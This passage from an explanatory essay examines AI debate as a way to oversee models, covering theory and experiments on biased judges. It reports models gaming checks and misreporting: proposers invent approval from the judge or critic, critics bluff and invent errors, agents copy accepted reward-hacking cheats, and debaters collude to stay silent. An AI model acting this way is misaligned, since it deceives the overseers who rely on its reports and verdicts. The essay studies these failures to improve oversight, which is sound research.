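The example of the two lawyers shows how much the verdicts depend on the judge. The judge's utility is exactly the sum of the lawyers' utilities, so their interests meet the convex-hull condition with no error. If the judge is rational, the lawyers reveal everything and all 300 verdicts are correct. Now suppose the lawyers, with interests as opposed as before, argue about ambiguous evidence to a juror who picks the best-fitting story. The juror started out thinking that each defendant was probably guilty, so in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model the juror convicts all 300, including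 the 100 who are innocent.

### When every provider gains from the same error

The convex-hull condition can also fail because the providers agree. Suppose the doctor values drug A at 6 and drug B at 4, while one provider values them at 3 and 7 and the other at 1 and 9. Both providers prefer B, and so does every weighted average of them. If the doctor is about to prescribe B by mistake, neither provider gains by telling her. The paper allows the weights to add up to less than 1, but even then the smallest possible ε on this scale is 1. The theorem then guarantees the doctor at least 6 − 2 = 4, which is what she gets from the wrong drug.

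Adding providers doesn't help unless at least one of them prefers A. Collina and colleagues use drug companies to show how the condition might arise, since each drug has one maker and the companies' biases cancel out. That holds for the choice between drugs, but if the patient doesn't need one, every company gains from recommending a drug anyway, and adding companies doesn't change that.

Their other reason for optimism is that developers may all aim at the user's interests and miss in different directions. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, a large enough group of models will meet the condition. The paper's formula for how many models are enough is

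k > [ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ] / 2ε²,

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With ten actions, ten states, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 5%, it gives 415 models. That is a sufficient number and fewer may do, but it is far more than the number of companies that build leading models. And no number is enough if the errors are shared, for example because the developers trained on similar data or with similar raters. In the film-rating test, the simple average of 100 simulated providers did worse than the best single one, which suggests that many of their errors went in the same direction.

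## When a rival AI gains by exposing a judge's error

An AI system that explains its opponent's trick to a judge has more to gain than a hotel that explains its rivals' hidden fee. The hotel wins no guests by doing so, but the judge has to choose between the two systems, so every vote the opponent loses goes to the system that explained the trick.

Otherwise the two situations match fairly well. Debaters seeking reward take the place of firms seeking profit, and the judge takes the place of the buyer. The hidden fee corresponds to whatever a debater does to exploit the judge's bias, such as padding an answer for a judge who likes length. Advertising the fee corresponds to telling the judge about the padding.

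The curse of debiasing depends on a discount that informed guests can take without paying the fee. A debater has no such discount to offer, so a judge who has noticed its padding has no similar reason to side with it.

Rewards also add up differently from profits, because in the debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, the proposer loses whatever the critic gains. The table compares these debates with the hotels and with the two credit-card issuers that can't cut their advertised price below zero.

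| What happens | Exposer | Rival | Buyer or judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest hotel teaches a rival's guest to avoid the $20 fee | No change | Loses $20 | Guest gains $16, after $4 of effort |
| One of two card issuers reveals the hidden charges and takes the whole market | Loses at least $5 per customer | Loses $15 per customer | Customer gains at least $20 |
| A critic exposes the proposer's trick and turns four of eight votes | Gains 0.5 | Loses 0.5 | Judge pays and receives nothing |

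The card issuers keep quiet because exposure would destroy a profit they share. Two debaters cannot both gain by keeping quiet, because their rewards always add up to one.

Buyers can also learn to avoid a fee after paying it repeatedly, but a frozen judge doesn't learn, so a critic has to expose the same trick in every debate. That uses up words the critic needs for the substance, and in Kenton and colleagues' main experiments it had at most 150. The debaters do learn, so a proposer that keeps losing when it pads its answers will stop padding them, even though the judge still favors long answers just as much.

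This success may not last. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to point out lies, so one can go back to lying and win for a while. Training against opponents saved from earlier stages sometimes prevents the cycle, but isn't guaranteed to.

### A judge who rewards style

An illustration with invented numbers shows when exposing a trick pays. One side argues for the true answer and the other for a false one. The judge gives each side

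score = evidence + 3 × style,

where style measures how fully a side uses some irrelevant manner of presentation, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The higher score wins. The true side has 2 points of evidence and the false side has 1.

| Who uses the style fully | True side's score | False side's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1 | True side |
| Both | 5 | 4 | True side |
| Only the false side | 2 | 4 | False side |
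| Only the true side | 5 | 1 | True side |

When both sides use the style equally, their bonuses cancel, but when only the false side can use it, the bias decides the verdict. Even if both sides use it, the false side wins whenever its use exceeds the true side's by more than a third, because that is enough to outweigh the true side's one-point lead in evidence.

Suppose the true side tells the judge that the style is irrelevant. If the judge believes this and ignores style, the true side wins 2 to 1. A true side that was losing 4 to 2 therefore gains by telling the judge, even if the judge probably won't believe it. But if both sides use the style, the true side leads by one point with or without the warning, so neither side can gain by mentioning the style, even if the reward depends on the size of the lead.

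If the side arguing for the truth can copy the style, it does better to copy it than to expose it. Copying turns a 4–2 defeat into a certain 5–4 win, whereas exposure works only if the judge believes it. Training will therefore tend to produce copying where it is possible and exposure where it isn't. Either side can easily copy padding, but only the side that agrees with the judge can appeal to what the judge already believes.

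A judge's bias can still do harm when it is offset. Developers who keep only the proposer's first answer get a model that has learned to pad its answers, even if every verdict in training was right.

Exposing a judge's bias helps whichever side the bias hurts, which may be the side that is wrong. If only the side that is right uses the style the judge favors, the wrong side can expose the bias and lose by one point instead of four. This is worth doing if the wrong side wins more of the judge's votes when the gap is smaller.

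So far the judge has applied the warning to both sides, but a judge might instead hold the style against only the side accused of using it. Suppose both sides use the style fully and the false side accuses the true one. The false side then wins 4 to 2, even though it uses the style just as much. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish misleading behavior that an opponent has revealed, even if the verdict then fails to answer the original question. In this example, such a rule gives both sides a reason to expose the style, but it also gives the false side a way to win.

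### Whether the judge believes the warning

A critic that can identify a wrong answer may still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify a fixed model's solutions as right or wrong, which it learned to do reasonably well. They trained another to persuade the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, using the known answers in its reward, but it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from.

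*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. The judges that didn't benefit summarised the critic's opening as if it were testimony. Adding an opponent made one of these judges, gpt-oss, less careful. It checked the argument in 67% to 82% of consultancies, depending on the format, but in only 16% to 31% of debates.

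Believing every warning does not make a judge safer, because false accusations then work as well as true ones. In some training runs, critics have overwhelmed the judge with false accusations. A debater that expects to lose has particular reason to make them. Irving and colleagues note that when only winning counts, a player who is behind will gamble, as Go players do by starting a large fight. They suggest graded scores to discourage this.

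The opponent also has to find the trick before exposing it. *AI safety via debate* raises the possibility of letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which would make a deliberate lie trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. An honest mistake may be harder to find. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore requires that honesty be the best strategy even for debaters with realistic limits on computing power. It focuses especially on obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

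### A judge who starts on the wrong side

Suppose the judge in the illustration expects the false answer to be right and gives it a head start of 2 points. If both sides use the style fully, the false side now wins 6 to 5. If the style is exposed, the false side still wins 3 to 2. The true side has to find more evidence or attack the judge's expectation directly.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give this kind of addition a formal basis. In one of their models, the debaters present independent pieces of evidence on a yes-or-no question, and the judge updates by Bayes' rule. They measure the judge's belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the answer is yes. The final belief is

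starting belief + total strength of the evidence for yes − total strength of the evidence for no.

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one answer than under the other. If it is three times as likely when the answer is yes, it adds the logarithm of 3 to the case for yes. Each side does best by presenting its strongest evidence, and the order of speaking makes no difference. The judge's final belief is off by the difference in total strength between the evidence one side had no time to present and the evidence the other side had no time to present.

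If the points in the illustration are natural log-odds, a one-point lead for the true answer means the judge gives it a probability of about 73%. That probability falls to 12% when only the false side uses the style, and to 27% when both sides use it and the false answer has its head start.

The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model is not swayed by style and starts from the correct belief. They suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts from the wrong belief, but leave the analysis to future work. In their formula, an error in the starting belief shifts the final belief by the same amount however well the two sides argue. The side arguing for the truth can overcome that error only with enough extra evidence.

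### Enough turns, and the last word

In Kovařík and Carey's basic model, the answer to a question depends on several separate facts. The debaters know all the facts and take turns revealing one at a time. They don't lie, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it, but they choose which facts to reveal. The judge estimates the answer from the revealed facts without taking into account that the debaters chose them. Each debater is rewarded for giving an answer closer to that estimate than its opponent's.

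If each side has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, the honest debater wins, because either debater can reveal all the facts on its own. With one turn too few, the outcome can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 11 of its bolts are tight, and each debater has ten turns. All the bolts are tight, but the honest debater can show only ten of them, and the opponent uses its turns on irrelevant facts. A judge who started out thinking that each bolt had a 90% chance of being loose will still give the bridge only a 10% chance of being safe.

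Debate can fail in different ways on other questions. If the judge has to decide whether the number of tight bolts is odd, and expects most bolts to be loose, each tight bolt a debater points out reverses the judge's opinion, so the last speaker can win. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that the honest one needs one or more turns to explain away.

In this model, a judge's wrong starting belief does no harm once the debaters have revealed every relevant fact, because the judge has nothing left to guess. It matters if the debate ends before then, and Kovařík and Carey warn that failures they constructed for extreme cases might become normal with a biased judge. Extra turns don't protect a judge who misreads the facts.

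They also propose a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If reversing the order of speaking changes the rewards substantially, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. In their model of independent evidence, the test would miss an error in the judge's starting belief, because that belief shifts the outcome but the order never matters.

In the style example, a false side that saves the style for its final turn wins 4 to 2, unless the true side has warned the judge in advance. If the true side speaks last, it can expose the style and the false side can't reply. In debates between a proposer and a critic, the critic may always have the last word, whether it is right or wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest having both sides speak at the same time, holding the debate twice, with the order reversed the second time, or giving the disadvantaged side extra points, as Go does for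 the player who moves second.

### When both sides prefer silence

Kovařík and Carey describe a bargain between debaters of the form "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". It becomes attractive when their rewards no longer add up to a constant, for example if both earn something whenever both answers look good. Irving and colleagues reject rewarding both debaters for apparent honesty because the two could tell lies that are consistent with each other.

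Repeated debates don't create this problem by themselves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two evenly matched debaters meet many times and each knows a trick the other uses. If both keep quiet, each earns an average of 0.5. A debater that exposes the other earns 1 in that debate. The other can retaliate later, but when the rewards always add up to one, the exposer can still secure an average of 0.5 by playing well, so it loses nothing by speaking up. Irving and colleagues make the general point that repeating a zero-sum debate doesn't change the best way to play it.

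Now suppose that a satisfied judge gives each debater 0.8 when neither exposes the other. A debater that exposes its opponent still scores 1 in that debate, but if they expose each other from then on, each scores 0.5 per debate. The first to expose the other gains 0.2 once and loses 0.3 in every later debate. Staying silent gives a higher expected total score as long as the chance of each further debate is above 40%.

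In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents repeatedly check each other's work for a shared reward. Both agents approved without the required evidence in 65% of episodes, but this fell to 1% after training that rewarded reliance on evidence. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in debate, but this did no better than having no critic. Collusion is only one possible explanation for that result.

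A constant-sum reward restrains debaters only if they are trying to win it. Kenton and colleagues point out in their post on the experiments that AI systems that are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They recommend starting with models that don't yet collude and training them through debate before using debates to catch bad behavior.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) argues that the rivalry between debaters is the problem. It reports that debaters invent evidence, sound overconfident and repeat each other's arguments almost word for word. In its model, competing debaters leave the judge no better informed than without a debate. It proposes rewarding both debaters for reducing uncertainty about the right answer, so that they work together. But a developer who doesn't know the right answer can't measure this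 directly. If the developer has to use the judge's approval instead, both debaters benefit from the same bias and neither gains by exposing it.

### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines what AI agents do with a flaw in the judge when they are teammates rather than rivals. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. Their instructions forbade code tailored to the test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An automatic check accepted any code that passed, including code tailored to the faulty test.

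When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The experiment shows how readily agents can copy a teammate's cheat, but it doesn't test debate, because no agent stood to gain from a teammate's loss.

Vaid also tested whether rejecting a cheat stops it from spreading. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. This may be partly because the record showed them working code, which they couldn't get by solving the problem honestly. If debaters respond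 similarly, a critic that exposes a trick may also teach it to others.

Warnings from honest teammates worked much better when the check hadn't already accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82% cheated when it was marked as accepted. A critic in a debate has this advantage because it speaks before the verdict.

Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid found the same pattern in the other OpenAI models and in two open models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5. Claude saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, although it had no opponent to beat.

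## Training rival models against a fixed AI judge

In an early experiment on training models to debate, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) examined only the judge's verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes how they trained a small model to argue about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, while training a consultant brought no such gain. But the researchers assigned the answers that the debaters defended, so the experiment couldn't show whether competition leads a model to better answers of its own.

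Kenton and colleagues measured both the judge's verdicts and the model's answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solves about two thirds of these problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The researchers did not use the known answers to set rewards, only to check the effects of training.

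A single model played both proposer and critic, and each batch of attempts trained it about equally in both roles. It could reason privately, but the judge and the opponent saw only its final text. Each role's reward was its share of the judge's votes. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the proposer without a critic, using the same judge. They also trained the proposer with rewards for matching the known answers, which gives a rough upper limit on performance.

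On problems kept out of training, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6% when trained with the judge alone, 74.7% with a critic added, and 77.3% with the known answers. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the known answers. It made a more important difference after the peak, when the accuracy of the proposer trained without a critic fell even as its reward kept rising. The proposer trained with a critic stayed near its peak accuracy. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training, and without a critic would easily train past the peak.

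### How the judge's accuracy moved

The Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues use to score the judge, takes account of all four possible outcomes. Write TP for the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN for the right answers it rejects, FP for the wrong answers it accepts and TN for the wrong answers it rejects. The coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

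In an invented example, 70 of 100 answers are right throughout training. Early on, the judge accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.52. Later it accepts 68 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones. The proposer's average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.93. The share of correct verdicts falls only from 80% to 73%, but the coefficient falls to 0.25.

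In the real experiment, the coefficient fell steadily when the proposer trained alone and stayed stable for much longer when it faced a critic. The text that the proposer learned to write on its own shows that it was fooling the judge. The coefficient can also fall because a proposer stops making obvious mistakes, which leaves the judge with only the subtle ones.

### What the proposer learned alone

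The proposer's most common trick was to impersonate the judge or the critic by adding comments to its solution in which one of them approved of the answer. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also wrote in a very authoritative tone, relied on unjustified shortcuts and sometimes claimed that the problem was flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and often just repeated the proposer's steps.

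In one problem, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and the secretary has typed the eighth by lunchtime. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer counted the ways in which some of the first seven letters could remain and got 2⁷, or 128, assuming that the ninth letter always comes next. In fact, the secretary may already have typed the ninth letter, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and the total is 704. The proposer wrote that "Bob", the critic's name in the prompts, could find no flaws and that the judge found the logic clean. The judge accepted the answer, although no critic had taken part.

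Unlike a mathematical method, a trick of this kind works on almost any problem. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training problems to a fifth, the proposer hacked the judge sooner. They suggest that a model can generalise an exploit from a few problems more easily than it can generalise mathematical skill.

A model can also learn to fool a judge without impersonation. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers it learned to accept were shorter on average than before, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result. They also fooled models from other developers. A panel of three judges that had to be unanimous accepted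 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training.

### What changed when a critic could reply

Late in the training with a critic, the only tricks Kenton and colleagues still saw from those the proposer had learned when trained alone were shortcuts and occasional complaints about the problem. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which persuaded the judge. In one case, it explained in fewer than 100 words that the proposer's minimum was impossible because an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one at that value. The judge then correctly rejected the answer.

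The critic also learned to raise minor objections, such as that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. These sometimes won a vote or two but seldom a majority. Early in training the critic often called a solution right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because training rewarded rejections.

The judge was frozen, so it remained as easy to fool as before, but the critic made fooling it less rewarding. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly which tricks the critic prevented or how. It may have exposed some of them directly. Inventing a statement of approval from Bob may also stop working when the real Bob speaks next.

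Debate training was also slower, which complicates the comparison. To keep it stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of each batch taught the proposer to solve problems. Judge hacking might therefore have come later only because the proposer was learning more slowly. The higher peak counts against this explanation, as does a test that matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training. In that test, neither role seemed to improve consistently after about 40% of the run, so there was little sign that the proposer was still learning the same tricks. Training a proposer alone at the slower rate would have made a cleaner comparison.

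The 2-point difference in peak accuracy is also less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised peak accuracy, but warn that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They made three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the known answers.

### When the critic could write as much as it liked

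Those four debate runs all limited the critic's visible text to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer text and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward length. Adding a rival had created a new way to hack the judge, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed during training.

The proposer had no word limit on its solution in any run, so both sides could write at length, but their use of the bias still didn't cancel out. Kenton and colleagues think the critic had the advantage because it saw the solution before replying and could adapt its attack, while the proposer had to write a solution that could withstand any attack.

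When a critic wins regardless of the answer, the small differences in reward that remain can easily depend on something other than correctness.

Kenton and colleagues enforced the word limits with instructions and a penalty that grew with the excess. Results were similar at 50, 100 and 150 words, although at 150 the critic used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. They report that critics wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge reject solutions because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The limits reduced judge hacking by the critic but did not eliminate it, and the researchers think debate training leads to such hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

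A short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Choosing the limit is harder without known answers. A developer would notice if a critic won nearly every debate, but the reason could be that nearly every solution is wrong.

### A weaker judge and a reply to the critic

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The judge could no longer solve most problems itself, so it had to rely on what the two sides told it. A proposer trained alone hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order.

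With the extra reply, the proposer trained with the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a critic. The weakened judge's coefficient was lower but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast the coefficient declines may matter more than its starting level, though a lower level does slow learning. This fits Gupta and Joshi's model of a noisy judge.

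In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the extra reply brought no advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also found no benefit from rebuttals when the debaters were untrained.

The arguments were often poor. When arguing to the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer responded with capital letters and accusations of its own. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read both sides' replies than when it read only the critic's attack. In these runs, competition improved the proposer's first answer but also taught both roles to argue dishonestly.

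### Two solutions and no argument

Kenton and colleagues also tried competition without a critic, showing the judge two solutions to the same problem and asking which was better. The winner earned 1 and the loser 0. They hoped that a correct solution would make it harder for a wrong one to fool the judge. Instead, the proposer learned to hack the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

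Part of the reason may be that the two solutions are often both right or both wrong. If 70% of solutions are right and the two attempts are independent, this happens in 58% of pairs. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the true share is probably higher. The judge still has to give one solution in such a pair the full reward, so it must choose based on something other than correctness, such as style. When both solutions are wrong, the more persuasive one gets the full reward.

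The two proposers competed for the same reward, but neither could tell the judge what was wrong with the other's solution. A proposer could win by making its own solution more appealing. This preliminary experiment suggests that the chance to criticise matters more than the presence of a competitor.

### Better answers with worse verdicts

A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, used easier problems from the standard MATH collection. It trained Qwen3-30B with a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. As in the Gemini experiment, one model played both the proposer and the critic, and the judge stayed fixed.

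The proposer's answers improved during debate training. With the weak judge, they were more accurate than after training without a critic, but less accurate than after training with the known answers. In the longer debates, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, usually for being incomplete. It had also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

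The proposer could keep improving because right answers still earned more than wrong ones, even though both usually lost.

With a stronger judge, the same attacks appeared more slowly, and debate had no clear advantage over training the proposer alone. The published comparison used one random seed, and the researchers had spent more effort refining the debate prompts than the proposer-only prompts. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the judge's verdicts and the quality of the answers can move in opposite directions than that debate produces better answers.

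### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated it by choosing the best of many attempts. For each question, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In a longer version, the model also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge read the arguments and estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

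The group could then calculate what would happen if a proposer drew n solutions at random and kept the one the judge liked best. Rank the N available solutions from 1, the worst, to N, the best. The proposer keeps the solution ranked r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, ten draws include the judge's favorite about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. The critic can also draw several critiques and keep the one that lowers the judge's estimate the most. Giving one side more draws shows the effect of stronger competition from that side.

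The experiment covered 28 questions: programming tasks, visual puzzles and mathematical proofs written in Lean. On the programming tasks, selecting solutions solely for the judge's approval raised that approval but lowered accuracy. On the puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced the judge's approval and raised accuracy on the programming tasks and the proofs. Adding a rebuttal then improved results on the programming tasks and puzzles but worsened them on the proofs. Giving the proposer more room to think instead didn't match the gains from debate on the programming tasks or puzzles, but it did better than debate on the proofs.

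Selecting the most damaging critique instead of a random one made almost no difference overall. It helped on some programming tasks because the best critiques contained a specific case in which the program would fail. In one example, the judge was 59% confident in a wrong program after reading a critique without a valid failing case, and 0% confident after reading a critique with one.

The winning critique was partly wrong. The task was to calculate how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point in a network. For a center point joined to two outer points, the program gave 6, and the critic told the judge that the right number was 4. The right number is 5, because the walker reaches one outer point on the first step and then needs 4 more steps on average to reach the other. The critic was right that the program failed, so the judge's trust happened to lead to the right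 verdict, but a judge that had checked the calculation would have found the critic's error too.

In a follow-up analysis posted with the study, averaging the judge's estimate over many ordinary critiques helped much more than finding the most damaging critique, except on the programming tasks with rebuttals. Averaging reduces random error, so part of the critic's benefit in this experiment may have come from steadier verdicts rather than from exposing the judge's consistent errors.

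These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, who found that a critic that didn't train alongside the proposer was no better than no critic. Training can produce new tricks and carry successful ones from one question to the next, whereas selection from 50 attempts only picks among the tricks the model tried on that question. A proposer in training can therefore learn what a fixed critic misses, much as it learns what a fixed judge misses. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that its proposer may not have been under enough pressure for a better critic to matter.

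### Why the results differ

The table sorts the experiments by whether the judge's verdicts stayed accurate and whether the answers improved.

| Experiment | Did verdicts stay accurate? | Did answers improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, proposer alone | No, they worsened steadily | At first, then they got worse |
| Same judge, critic with a word limit | Yes, for much longer | Yes, and the gain lasted |
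| Same judge, critic without a word limit | No, the critic won almost every time | No, accuracy collapsed |
| Weakened judge, critic and rebuttal | They declined slowly from a lower level | Yes, almost as much as with the normal judge and a critic |
| Two solutions side by side | No, the proposer hacked the judge faster | Less than when the judge saw one solution |
| MATH problems, weak judge and critic | No, the judge rejected more right answers | Yes |
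| Arcadia Alignment, critic added | The study focused on answers | Yes, compared with selection by the judge alone |
| Arnesen and colleagues, assigned answers | Yes, they improved | Not tested |
| Zhou, no opponent | No, the judge accepted most wrong answers | No |

Problem difficulty affects which side has more to gain from fooling the judge. Zhou points out that a judge's approval rate can exceed the proposer's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, because only a wrong answer can be wrongly accepted. Similarly, a critic can gain from false accusations only when the answer is right. If 73% of answers are right, a critic wins 27% of the time when the judge always rules correctly, and every time when it can persuade the judge of anything. If 95% are right, a critic facing a judge that always rules correctly wins only 5% of the time, so it has even more to gain from lying.

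This may help explain the spurious attacks on the MATH problems. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could solve most of them before training, and that the judge could already assess most solutions. They think the researchers handicapped the model for this reason, by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. On the harder problems in the Gemini experiment, the critic had more real mistakes to find and could think for longer before writing.

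The critic on the MATH problems could also write several times as much as the 150 words Kenton and colleagues allowed, and it had the last word in the longer debates. In the Gemini runs with a rebuttal, the proposer had the last word. The judges also differed in strength: Llama 3.1 8B was far weaker than the model it judged, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began at about the same level as the model it judged. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, but the Gemini runs without word limits show that restrictions on the critic can decide the outcome even when the problems and the judge stay the same.

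Very small models may fail for other reasons. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with about a billion parameters in a version of debate where one model splits a claim into parts and the other estimates the probability of each part. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled into uninformative behavior, even though the rewards followed a theory that favors honesty. The estimating model was also being trained, and a stronger model checked the final claims, so the setup differs from training against a fixed judge.

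### Bad habits that training removes slowly

A model may already have a bad habit when debate training begins. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild case by instructing the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. The proposer soon learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, with or without a critic. When they also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's answers improved about as much as they did with an ordinary critic.

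In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained a critic to defer to a liar on health questions, even though it knew the right answers, while leaving it able to challenge lies on other subjects. They then trained it with a judge that always gave it a reward of 1 for contradicting a lie. If the critic deferred to a lie about health, the judge penalised it with probability c and otherwise gave it the same reward, for an average of 1 − c. Challenging a lie about health therefore earned the critic c more on average than accepting it.

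With a perfect judge, the critic went from catching 8% of the health lies to 74% by the end of training, and it was still improving. A critic without the habit of deferring had levelled off at about 90% much earlier. With weaker judges, the critic recovered more slowly, and the gap between the two critics grew. The judge's occasional mistakes never made deferring the better strategy, but they reduced the reward for stopping.

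When Brown and colleagues used real language models as judges, the critic recovered slightly less than with artificial judges that caught the same share of lies. They suggest the language models may have missed the same questions each time, so the critic could keep deferring on them without being penalized. They didn't test this explanation, but it matches the difference between a biased judge and one that makes random errors.

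They also trained two debaters with instructions to answer health questions wrongly and other questions normally. Accuracy recovered much more slowly on health questions than on the rest, and longer debates slowed the recovery further. Collusion doesn't explain this, because the judges usually penalised the bad answers and the debaters agreed with each other less often on health than on other subjects. The choice of judge made little difference.

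This seems to have happened because improvement on other subjects stopped carrying over to health, which made up only about 14% of the training questions. When Brown and colleagues raised that share to half, accuracy recovered at the same rate on health and other subjects. When they removed the instruction to answer health questions wrongly, training on other subjects alone was enough to restore accuracy on health. Kenton and colleagues' instruction to answer wrongly covered every problem, so every debate gave the model an incentive to abandon it, compared with only about one debate in seven in Brown and colleagues' experiment.

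## How judges' biases fare when they read a debate

A debater in training has many chances to discover what its judge gets wrong. In several experiments, researchers skip the training and start from a weakness they already know about. They write a trick into one side's speeches, or recruit judges who hold a mistaken belief, and measure whether those judges reach the right answer after reading both sides. The results show how much an opponent protects a biased judge, but they can't show which tricks training would teach, because no debater earns a reward.

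### Four tricks in a detective story

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about who was guilty in a short detective story. The judges never saw the story. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each debater gave an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal.

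Each of the four stories had 17 versions. In the plain version, neither side used a trick. In the others, one side kept returning to the facts it had presented first (anchoring), relied on a logical fallacy, used legal and forensic jargon, or wrote more. That side accused the culprit in half of these versions and the innocent suspect in the other half.

The side that spoke first won 67% of the votes when it used a trick and 50% when its opponent did. Tricks therefore shifted the vote towards the side using them by half that difference, an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated shift was largest for length, at 11.1 points, and smallest for fallacies, at 7.1. But only about 75 people judged each trick, and none of the four effects was statistically significant by itself.

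In the plain debates, the first speaker won 71% of the votes, slightly more than when it used a trick. In the raw votes, only the second speaker did better with a trick, winning 50% instead of 29%. Just 72 people judged plain debates, so this comparison is rough.

About 51% of verdicts were right, with or without a trick. The tricks helped the true side as often as the false one, so accuracy didn't fall. But in training, a debater would have had a reason to use them whichever answer it defended.

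In one of the stories, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a party. The culprit's high heels leave marks in the carpet, while the innocent suspect, a colonel, wears a suit with large pockets. Of the judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence, 85% were right, compared with 25% of those who gave other reasons. One judge who had read a padded case against the colonel found his pockets more convincing than the marks. But relying on physical evidence didn't protect judges from the tricks, since those who did so across all four stories still sided with the debater using the trick 69% of the time.

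### An opponent that never replied

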